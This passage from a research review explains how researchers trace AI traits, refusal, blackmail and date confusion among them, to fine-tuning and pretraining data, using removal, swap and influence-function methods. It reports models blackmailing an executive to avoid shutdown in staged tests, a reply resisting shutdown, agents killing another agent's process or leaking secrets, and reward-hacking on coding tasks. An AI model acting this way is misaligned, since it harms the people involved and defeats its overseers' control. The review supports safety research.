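Overall, both changes moved the midtrained model toward the fine-tuned one on every behaviour, and for some they closed the gap entirely. Clear gaps remained for bold type, validation of feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that came back weakly or not at all after training on coding problems. Starting with "Okay," did not increase refusal.

In another test, the researchers took responses from the published model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had each model continue them. The midtrained model continued the same way for most behaviours, but not for refusing or validating feelings, which suggests that SFT taught those two.

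If midtraining supplies the character, removal should work better on a model that skipped midtraining. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the pretrained version of OLMo for four times as long, enough to make it a coherent assistant, and repeated the removals for two behaviours. Targeted removal was somewhat more effective than before, especially for validating feelings. Training on narrow subsets also reproduced less of the full assistant's behaviour. Both results fit the midtraining explanation, although models that scored lower on a behaviour were often worse assistants too.

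The distinction only partly predicts what a developer can remove. Validating feelings looks like a taught behaviour, but removing examples from the midtrained model's SFT data did not reduce it.

### Swapping the responses in Gemini 3 Flash

Deleting an example removes both the prompt and the response, and the model can still rely on what it has learned elsewhere. A swap test keeps the prompt and replaces the response with one from another model. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a set of such tests on Gemini 3 Flash.

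The team studied three traits that this model shows after SFT but the fine-tuned OLMo 3 does not. The first is blackmail, in a staged scenario that reveals a secret the model could exploit. The second is date confusion, in which the model expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when it summarises documents from that year. The third is negative emotion, which the researchers provoked by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong.

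They drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data and assembled four sets of responses to them. One set was the responses already in OLMo's data, which two other open models had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

Blackmail and date confusion persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and largely disappeared when they came from OLMo's data. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the responses must have caused the difference. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also tended to follow the teacher's. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on the teacher, so it probably comes from something specific to Gemini's own SFT prompts.

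The researchers then mixed the two sets of responses. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's responses, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini's responses was enough to produce blackmail.

Next, the researchers looked for subsets with disproportionate influence. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date, and for 540, at least one involved role-play. The table shows what happened to date confusion when the researchers treated the date prompts differently from the rest, and what happened to blackmail when they treated the role-play prompts differently.

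| Responses to all other prompts | Subset has Gemini's responses | Subset dropped | Subset has OLMo's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Trait present | Trait present | Trait absent |
| OLMo's | Trait present | Trait absent | Trait absent |

Using Gemini's responses for the subset of fine-tuning examples turned the trait on, and using OLMo's responses turned it off, even though more than 90% of the data stayed the same. Removing the subset had almost no effect. Google DeepMind calls these subsets both sufficient and necessary for the traits.

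### What "necessary" is compared with

The subsets are not necessary by the usual removal test, because the trait survives without them. They count as necessary only if one compares Gemini's responses with OLMo's to the same prompts. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they test different things.

When a removal test replaces the removed examples, the measured effect includes the effect of the replacements. Deleting the role-play responses alone has almost no effect on the blackmail rate, so nearly all the effect of the swap must come from OLMo's 540 responses, which lower the rate. Gemini's role-play responses can produce blackmail when added to a dataset that otherwise doesn't produce it, but they aren't necessary for it in a dataset full of Gemini's other responses.

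Other runs support this reading. Almost every subset that the team tried had some effect on blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where one model or the other had refused, raised blackmail even though these were less than 1% of the data. Gemini's responses to many kinds of prompt therefore seem able to produce the trait. If so, losing the role-play responses probably would not have ended it while 9,460 of Gemini's other responses remained. Active suppression by OLMo's responses is a better explanation.

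Baines and colleagues similarly found that a small share of contrary examples nearly eliminated the preference that charter documents had given their AI dispatchers. A few direct demonstrations can determine how a model behaves in situations that the rest of its training leaves open.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deletion with replacement more exactly. In one experiment, the researchers selected the 2.5% of OLMo 2 7B's SFT examples that they estimated did most to increase refusal. Deleting these examples changed the model's score on a test of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.78, where higher is safer. Keeping the prompts but rewriting the responses to oppose refusal lowered the score to 0.33. The same contrast appeared in four models when the behaviour was admitting that a question has no known answer.

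The same experiment shows why a large effect from a swap is poor evidence about the original source. Rewriting an equal number of randomly chosen examples lowered the score to 0.35, almost as far. Those examples had no special role in making the model refuse, so most of the drop reflects the strength of the new responses. The choice of examples mattered more on another safety test, where the score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with the selected examples and to 0.63 with random ones. A swap test therefore needs a control that swaps the same number of random responses. Google DeepMind's random mixtures provide this control for date confusion, where the date prompts had far more effect than 7% of the data normally would.

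These results also qualify the claim that filtering the fine-tuning examples can remove refusal. Rosser and Lee succeeded by removing 10% and 25% of the examples, which a probe or a language model had chosen. Deleting 2.5%, chosen by influence scores, had almost no effect.

The Gemini study's method requires a comparison model without the trait, but the fine-tuned OLMo 3 may avoid blackmail only because it is too weak to attempt it. OLMo's reasoning almost never mentions that blackmail is possible, so its behavior doesn't show that its training data taught it restraint.

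This matters less for the swaps, because every run trained the same pretrained Gemini 3 Flash. The version trained on OLMo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to act. Its lower rate of blackmail therefore seems to reflect a change in disposition as well as a slightly weaker ability to notice the opportunity.

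### Phantom transfer

The Gemini results suggest that a model's responses can pass on a trait without showing it. Researchers first studied this effect as subliminal learning. In their experiments, a model with a preference for dogs wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer dogs too. The effect largely depended on the two models having the same starting parameters.

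Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a form of transfer that works between model families. A teacher model's fondness for a country or a religion passed to students through ordinary-looking answers, even when the researchers filtered out answers with visible traces of it or paraphrased every answer. They suspect that different models learn the same associations in pretraining, so a slight slant in wording or framing points them toward the same subject. Transfer was stronger with open-ended prompts, which fits this explanation because such prompts leave more room for a slant.

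Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, looked for the same effect with behavior more harmful than fondness for a country. The experiment involved training agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent at work, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process to free up resources. To make a second dataset, Dixit had Gemini remove those steps and any references to their results. A third dataset contained records that were benign from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset separately, then tested how often the model leaked confidential information in a staged scenario.

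| Training data | Rate of leaking |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.6% |
| Public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Benign from the start, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Benign from the start, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| With harmful steps | 24.9% |
| With harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps made practically no difference. The benign records account for about half of the increase over the original model, so even harmless fine-tuning can erode good behaviour. The other half, about nine points, appears only with records that Gemini wrote under instructions to include harmful steps, and it remained after those steps were removed.

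Dixit concludes that the generating process leaves a misaligned tendency spread through the whole record. That is plausible, but the filtered and benign records differ in other ways. Gemini wrote the filtered records around an obstacle that the agent had to remove, and filtering out steps also changed the mix of tools. Traces of the obstacle, or work that looked oddly incomplete, might have had a separate effect. The leaking rates come from one scenario with one wording, and blackmail stayed below 3% for every model, which is too low to support much of a conclusion.

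### Why the trait survives

The simplest explanation is that the filter misses mild cases. A filter for blackmail removes threats but leaves in responses where the assistant readily adopts whatever role the prompt suggests. Google DeepMind thinks Gemini learned to blackmail in roughly this way, with its responses transferring a readiness to play roles, which leads to blackmail in the test scenario. Date confusion also rises smoothly with Gemini's share of the responses, which fits this explanation because each additional response could add a little more doubt about dates.

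Mild cases are a less convincing explanation for OLMo 3. The language model that rated the examples was instructed to look for indirect influence, and removing a quarter of the data should have removed many mild cases along with the obvious ones. It is also hard to see how coding problems could contain mild cases of political liberalism.

The signal for a trait could be diffuse, with nearly every example carrying a little of it in patterns that have no visible connection to the trait. The best evidence comes from experiments that filter smaller units than whole examples. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, researchers scored each token in the number sequences for its influence on a preference for some animal. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, training on only the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them. Selecting whole examples was less reliable, and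 for OLMo 3 7B it made almost no difference except with dogs. This is what one would expect if a few important tokens are scattered across many examples, although the method also failed in some cases for reasons the researchers could not identify.

A student may acquire the trait without any text from the teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students wrote their own responses to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token. The students became misaligned, more so than students that imitated the teacher's responses. With the same teacher, changing the prompts or responses changed how much misalignment the students acquired, while the teacher determined which kinds of task it affected most. A filter that checks text for harmful content could not catch this signal,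 because it lies in the teacher's probabilities. But these students started from the same model as their teacher, as in the original work on subliminal learning. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not start from the same model, so Google DeepMind regards its own results as evidence against ordinary subliminal learning.

The remaining explanation is that SFT selects a ready-made persona from the characters the model learned earlier. This accounts best for OLMo 3's generic habits. Starting the reasoning with "Okay," brings out some of these habits without any training examples, so neither mild cases nor hidden signals in the SFT data can explain those. Evidence from Askin and colleagues also supports this explanation. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples from almost any single topic and task reduced its misalignment nearly to zero everywhere, as if the examples had restored a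 whole character.

A persona fixed in pretraining cannot explain Gemini's blackmail and date confusion, since the same pretrained model lost both when it learned from other teachers. The three traits also don't change together, as they should if the model simply identified itself as Gemini and adopted all of Gemini's traits. A weaker version of the persona explanation could still be true. The model may infer from many small features of the responses what sort of assistant would write them, and adopt that assistant's other habits. The diffuse signal would then select the persona, as part of the same process.

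That version would also explain why dropping examples has little effect while swapping them has a large one. After a deletion, thousands of other responses are still evidence of the same assistant, whereas a swapped response is direct evidence that this assistant behaves differently when a date or a role comes up. That version is harder to reconcile with OLMo's refusals, which depended on a particular group of examples and stayed rare when the rest of the assistant's character appeared.

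## Working backward from a finished model

Before running an insertion or removal test, researchers have to suspect that a particular kind of text might matter, such as stories about AI, forum posts or role-play examples. They then train models to find out. Training data attribution scores every example in the data it searches, so it can point to text that nobody suspected. But the scores that Rosser and Lee tried on OLMo 3 were mostly no better than chance at choosing examples to remove, partly because of what such scores measure.

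### Turning a behaviour into a number

Attribution first requires expressing the behaviour as a quantity, f, that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. A common choice is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one particular response. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a conversation in which a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses and says it would prefer to go on existing and learning. Slight changes to the parameters make this reply more or less probable, and attribution aims to find which training examples raise its probability and which lower it.

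A single reply is a narrow measure of a disposition, because its score may reflect its subject or wording rather than the attitude it expresses. Paulo and colleagues built a broader f for their study of bad advice. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from the misaligned model, had another model rate them, and compared each rating with the average for its question. Their f rises when the model shifts from better to worse answers to the same question. Features that both kinds of answer share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel out.

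### The influence function

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an example z, a number that is high when the model predicts the example badly. With N training examples, training tries to minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Call the best parameters θ\*. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The best parameters now depend on ε, so write them as θ(ε). At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero:

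∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of J, known as the Hessian, the result is

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*)

This gives the change in the parameters. The chain rule turns it into a change in the behaviour:

df/dε = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

This last expression is the influence of z on f. Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N and adding a second copy corresponds to ε = 1/N. Multiplying the influence by ε gives the estimated change in f.

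Suppose a model with one parameter learns to predict a list of 100 numbers, and its loss on each is half the squared error. The best parameter is then the mean of the list, H is 1, and the influence of a number z on the parameter is z − θ\*. If the mean is 10 and one of the numbers is 50, the formula predicts that deleting the 50 will lower the mean by 40/100, or 0.400. The true drop is 40/99, or 0.404. The estimate is this close because the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point.

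−∇L(z, θ\*) is the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters, and ∇f is the direction in which the behaviour increases fastest. If the loss curved equally in all directions, the influence would depend only on how closely those two directions agree. H⁻¹ accounts for the other training examples, which resist the push from z more strongly in directions where the average loss rises more steeply. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, equal pushes move the parameters a hundred times as far in the flatter direction.

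### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. H may also have no inverse, because large networks have many equally good parameter settings and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is computed as if the model's outputs changed linearly with the parameters, and its curvature is never negative. The damping term λI adds a small positive curvature in every direction, so G + λI always has an inverse.

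This matrix is as large as H, so it needs further simplification. Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which treats the network's layers as independent and so breaks the matrix into one block per layer. Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. Each block therefore factors into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors have about 16 million each. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions from these factors but measures the curvature along each one directly, which makes the approximation more accurate.

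It takes less computation to multiply ∇f by the inverse matrix once, and then compare the result with the gradient of each training example, than to multiply every example's gradient by the inverse.

Even so, every candidate document needs its own gradient, which takes about as much compute as training on it. Grosse and colleagues narrowed the candidates by word overlap for some searches and shared each gradient among dozens of queries, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead stores a heavily compressed gradient for each example, so that new queries don't require recomputing it. The paper applies this method to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. That is a large fine-tuning set, but tiny beside a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

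For the reply about shutdown, the highest-scoring passage in the 52-billion-parameter model was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a departing crew to stay. The second described a man close to death in a desert, and the third, from a separate search, was a person's account of living with chronic illness. A model with 810 million parameters gave much less meaningful results. Its top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about bishops in America after the Revolution.

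The score supports only the claim that a little more weight on the Hal scene would have made the reply slightly more probable. It doesn't establish that the larger model learned to resist shutdown from Hal. Grosse and colleagues also computed the scores on a pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the reply, and they searched only part of the corpus. They found that influence was usually spread over many passages. The passages about the desert and the illness suggest that writing about people who want to go on living contributes too.

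### Scores from internal activity

Some methods avoid most of this calculation by using the model's internal activity. Researchers first find a direction v in that activity that corresponds to a concept, such as one that separates malicious responses from ordinary ones. *Concept Influence* keeps the influence formula but sets f to the strength of the activity along v, so the score depends less on the wording of any one response.

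The same work derives cheaper scores by dropping parts of the formula. Ignoring the curvature, along with the way activity depends on the parameters, leaves only the alignment between v and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity. One can approximate this by comparing two responses to a training prompt x, the response y in the training data and the response y′ that the model would have given by itself. With a for the internal activity, the score is

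v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

This is the projection difference. The vector filter also drops the model's own response and uses v · a(x, y). On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and influence functions took about 1,160 seconds, not counting the time needed to estimate the curvature.

The vector filter is also the easiest to misread. It gives a high score to any example that strongly expresses the concept, including examples that resemble what the model already produces and would therefore teach it little. The score measures resemblance to the behaviour, which predicts an example's effect better in some datasets than in others.

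### What a score estimates

The natural way to check a score is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and measuring the change in f, but this works poorly for a large network because changing the random seed usually alters the model far more than removing one example does. Suppose deleting a document changes the rate of a trait by 0.01 percentage points, while the rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would take about 320,000 runs with the document and as many without it.

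Fixing the seed and the order of the data helps, but this shows the example's effect in only one run, and the effect may differ in the next. Researchers therefore usually test scores on groups of examples. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained on 100 random subsets of a dataset, up to 100 times each, and checked whether the summed scores ranked the subsets correctly. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider such tests infeasible for larger models.

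Noise isn't the only obstacle. Influence functions in a neural network don't estimate the result of full retraining even if one could measure it perfectly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

- The formula describes a change that starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from the beginning and can end at a different solution.
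- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- The finished model has not fully converged, so further training would change it even with the same data.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software solves the equations only approximately.

They found that the three differences at the top of this list accounted for most of the mismatch, and that all three come from asking a different question. The question that influence functions answer fairly accurately has a name, the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the final parameters and hᵢ(θ) the model's output on example i. The function gives the parameters that minimise

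(1/N) Σ D(hᵢ(θ), hᵢ(θˢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. So one changes the weight of z while keeping the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. Removing z means using a negative ε, which makes the model worse at predicting z but otherwise changes it little.

Bae and colleagues compared the two standards on small networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they deleted 20 random examples one at a time and correlated the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones.

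| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the final parameters | Local response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, no single correlation is very reliable, but the last column is clearly different from the others. Later work has accepted the reinterpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the local response as the remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the practical scores as exact influences on the local response rather than poor approximations of retraining.

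Bae and colleagues argue that the local question is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for explaining where a trait came from. Some early documents might have helped a model form a concept of deception, which it then used to learn from thousands of later documents. Once the model has the concept, a little more weight on the early documents may change nothing. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events like this, in which training builds new internal mechanisms or reorganises existing ones. They checked that EK-FAC estimates the local response well, but not whether the local response captures how the model learned.

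Bae and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard influence function formula cannot represent the stage of training at which an example appeared. When applied to pretraining and fine-tuning data together, the formula assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, although fine-tuning may have made the model worse at predicting its pretraining text. Their method divides training into segments and uses a few saved versions of the model, six in their experiments, to follow an example's effect through the later segments. It outperformed influence functions on models trained in stages, but outsiders can rarely use it because it requires the intermediate versions.

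Reinforcement learning is harder still, because the model's own attempts become its training data. Suppose a model finds a way to cheat on a coding task and is rewarded. It then cheats more often, and many of its later attempts are rewarded cheats too. One can estimate the effect of the first cheat by giving it less weight and keeping the later attempts fixed. But this leaves out the first cheat's effect on those attempts, most of which the model might never have made without the first reward. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) proves that no amount of information from replaying fixed records of training is enough, in general, to recover the full effect. Rege also gives an example in which the full effect and the effect with later attempts fixed have opposite signs.

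### Why small effects do not add up

In a large corpus, the effect of any single example tends to be tiny. Dai and Gifford (2024) demonstrated this early on with image generators in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. They built most of their generators by averaging the outputs of 22 smaller models, and trained a different combination of those models on each data source. To remove a source, they switched off every model trained on it and generated the image again from the same random noise. This gave exact answers about the effect of removing a source, without retraining.

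The larger the training set, the less an image changed when Dai and Gifford removed its most influential source. In a generator of black-and-white digits trained on 190 sources, 14 of 3,731 images stayed identical, pixel for pixel, whichever single source they removed. They call such images unattributable. The images still depended on the training data as a whole, since the generator could not have drawn a digit without any data. Dai and Gifford did not test removing several sources at once.

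The method also shows why looking for similar text or images can mislead. In large training sets, removing the training image that looked most like a generated one often made no visible difference.

Overdetermination produces the same pattern in a trait. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents, each of which is enough to bring about the trait in a random 1% of responses, and nothing else produces it. If the documents act independently and have a total weight of w, the trait's rate is

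f(w) = 1 − 0.99ʷ

With all 1,000 documents, the rate is 99.996%. Each document's score is the slope of this curve at w = 1,000, about 0.00004 percentage points. Adding up these scores to predict the effect of removing documents gives the following results.

| Documents removed | Drop predicted by adding scores | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 points | 0.00004 points |
| 500 | 0.02 points | 0.7 points |
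| 900 | 0.04 points | 36.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.04 points | 100.0 points |

Each score is correct for a small change to one document. But each is calculated with the other 999 documents still there, so the sum of the scores is wrong by a factor of more than two thousand for the whole group.

A different choice of f would avoid the error in this example. The logarithm of the share of responses without the trait is w × log 0.99, so each document has the same effect on it however many others there are, and the effects add up exactly. But one can choose f this way only after knowing how the documents' effects combine. Changing f also doesn't help if the model's learning saturates. A model that has fully learned a lesson predicts further documents about it well, so their gradients shrink and their scores go to zero for every f. Shapley averages would give each document some credit, but they require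 measuring the effects of adding it to many smaller corpora.

Experiments show a milder form of the same weakness. Bae and colleagues (2022) found that the error from replacing a curve with a straight line rose sharply as they removed more examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to remove toxic language from a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting text.

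Redundancy was only part of the problem there, because the scores of whole documents mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common words and odd isolated tokens. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and suppressed about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. A removal can therefore fail because the trait has many sources or because the scores measured the wrong unit of text.

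### Attribution compared with insertion and removal

The three methods differ in more than cost.

| | Insertion test | Removal test | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this text raise the trait, given the rest of the corpus? | Does the trait depend on this text, given what replaces it? | Which examples would shift this behaviour if their weight changed slightly? |
| Must someone guess the text beforehand? | Yes | Yes | No, but the search covers only text that someone has and can afford to score |
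| Size of the change | Usually thousands of documents or more | From a few examples to a tenth of the corpus or more | A very small change in the weight of one example |
| Does it train a new model? | Yes | Yes | No, except to check the scores |
| What the result is about | A training recipe | A training recipe | One finished model, close to its final parameters |

Attribution estimates how sensitive a particular model is to a small change. It doesn't establish what caused a trait in that model, though the last row may suggest that it does. In the house fire example, the width of the open window affected the damage but did not start the fire.

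Attribution is still valuable because it can search without a guess, while the other two tests can't examine text that nobody has thought of. It can select candidates, which researchers then add or remove in a new training run. Matlin and colleagues also hope to use it to discover general properties of useful text, but they too require an intervention before concluding that changing the data would help. Several studies from 2026 check their attribution scores in this way, by retraining.

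### Ranking bad advice and testing the ranking

*Concept Influence*, published in February, compared four ways of scoring training examples, using datasets that were half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to math problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. They then ranked the examples by each score, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained again.

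Scoring by concept separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The activity scores, which take less compute, did well when the harmful examples resembled the evaluation, as the malicious opinions did. They were much less reliable for the wrong mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A score based on resemblance is likely to miss arithmetic mistakes because they don't look evil, even if training on enough of them makes a model worse in other ways.

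One example shows what ordinary influence functions can miss. The fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, and had also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic to see which groups had influenced this answer. Ordinary influence functions pointed to legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept score pointed to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, mostly in the harmful half of the data.

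The researchers also filtered a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the "evil" score rose only to 0.8. The vector filter had failed on mathematics but did best here, although the differences in "evil" scores were small.

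Ranking examples by influence is easier when a dataset mixes harmful and harmless ones, because a score can perform well by separating the two. In September, Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples in datasets made up entirely of bad advice about careers, education or cars, and found the ranking informative throughout. They divided the career examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time. The most influential group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the least influential produced about 20 points less.

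Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful text. Removing the fifth of the career examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference to misalignment, but removing the fifth with the highest influence reduced it. In a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC somewhat less well, yet filtering by EK-FAC worked at least as well. Influence scores therefore carry information about an example's effect that its apparent harmfulness does not. Paulo and colleagues could not identify that information. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence.

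The ranking may partly reflect how efficiently each example teaches the narrow behavior, giving bad career advice. An example that hardly teaches that behavior can't do much to cause broader misalignment. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

The ranking was also largely specific to one model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using OLMo's own. A developer who traces a trait in one model can't assume that the same examples matter most in another.

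Attribution is not necessarily the best way to choose data. Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on every task in their benchmark, and that a language model trained to classify text could match or beat attribution on some. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Attribution became much worse at finding the unsafe examples when the ordinary ones included polite refusals of similar unsafe requests, which cover the same subject but train the opposite behavior.

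### Persona features and a stand-in corpus

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) tried to trace a disposition back to pretraining. A leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that pretraining gives a model internal representations of malicious characters and that narrow fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens them. Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of web text these representations come from, and whether such text could cause the misalignment by itself.

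Researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on good advice in the same fields, which almost never had this effect. They then compared the internal activity of the two versions of each model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of content. Training on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant.

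To find out which features mattered, they increased one feature at a time in the well-behaved models. About a fifth of the 126 features they had selected produced misalignment. The strongest, which responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, more than harmful advice had. Increasing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the features can control the behaviour, but it doesn't show where the model learned them.

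For that step, Vetter and colleagues needed the pretraining data, which the developers of these models have not published. They used a million web documents from an open corpus, Dolma 3, as a substitute. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated it. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and control, accounts of abuse, and sarcastic or political blog posts. Dark fiction was prominent, but some features responded mainly to a mocking tone in texts on many subjects.

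Ranking text by how strongly it activates a feature shows what the feature responds to now, but not which text the feature came from. The documents may never have been in the models' training data, and even if they were, the features could have come from other text.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Fine-tuning on the raw text moved 21 of the 23 features in the expected direction. To test behaviour, they wrote a suitable prompt for each document and cleaned up the text while preserving its content and tone. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and responses inspired by the documents, and did the same with randomly chosen documents as a control. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B at the same training settings.

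| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, selected by feature | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written pairs based on selected documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Model-written pairs based on random documents | 4.0% | Similar to the row above |

The human-written text mostly made the model incoherent, and across three models it never caused clear misalignment. The model-written pairs caused some misalignment, but far less than the harmful advice, which had made 25% to 35% of this model's answers misaligned. Pairs based on the selected documents had a larger effect than pairs based on random ones, so the subject matter contributed. The pairs also worked when Vetter and colleagues based them on documents selected for a different model.

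The failure of the human-written text is weak evidence that such text has no influence in pretraining. A web page is an odd answer for an assistant to give, and models trained on the raw pages produced text that read more like a website than a reply. In pretraining, the same page would be one of billions to continue, and the model would not yet have an assistant character to damage. The success of the model-written pairs also does not show that the original pages taught the models anything, because GPT-4o-mini used each page only as a starting point and supplied the wording and conversational form itself.

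The study sets out to trace a disposition backward but ends in an insertion test, using new text modelled on documents from a stand-in corpus. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. They write that the direct test would be to filter out or add such documents during pretraining or midtraining, which was beyond their computing budget.

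## Did stories about evil AI cause Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic has the real training data and code for Claude, whereas Vetter and colleagues had to search a stand-in corpus. Still, Anthropic's published evidence about blackmail is less direct than tracing the behavior back through the training data, though people may well assume it has done this when it names the source of a trait.

The blackmail happened in a staged scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). A model handles email at a fictional company, where it learns that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the executive in up to 96% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, according to The Next Web, while GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their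 goals, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

### What Anthropic claimed

In May 2026 Anthropic posted an explanation on X, which Gulf News quoted in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company believed that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It said its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

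In a short public post about the research, Kutasov and colleagues conclude only that the behaviour came from the pretrained model and that post-training did too little to discourage it. In a longer technical post, they add that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, which often depicts AIs that behave worse than Anthropic would like.

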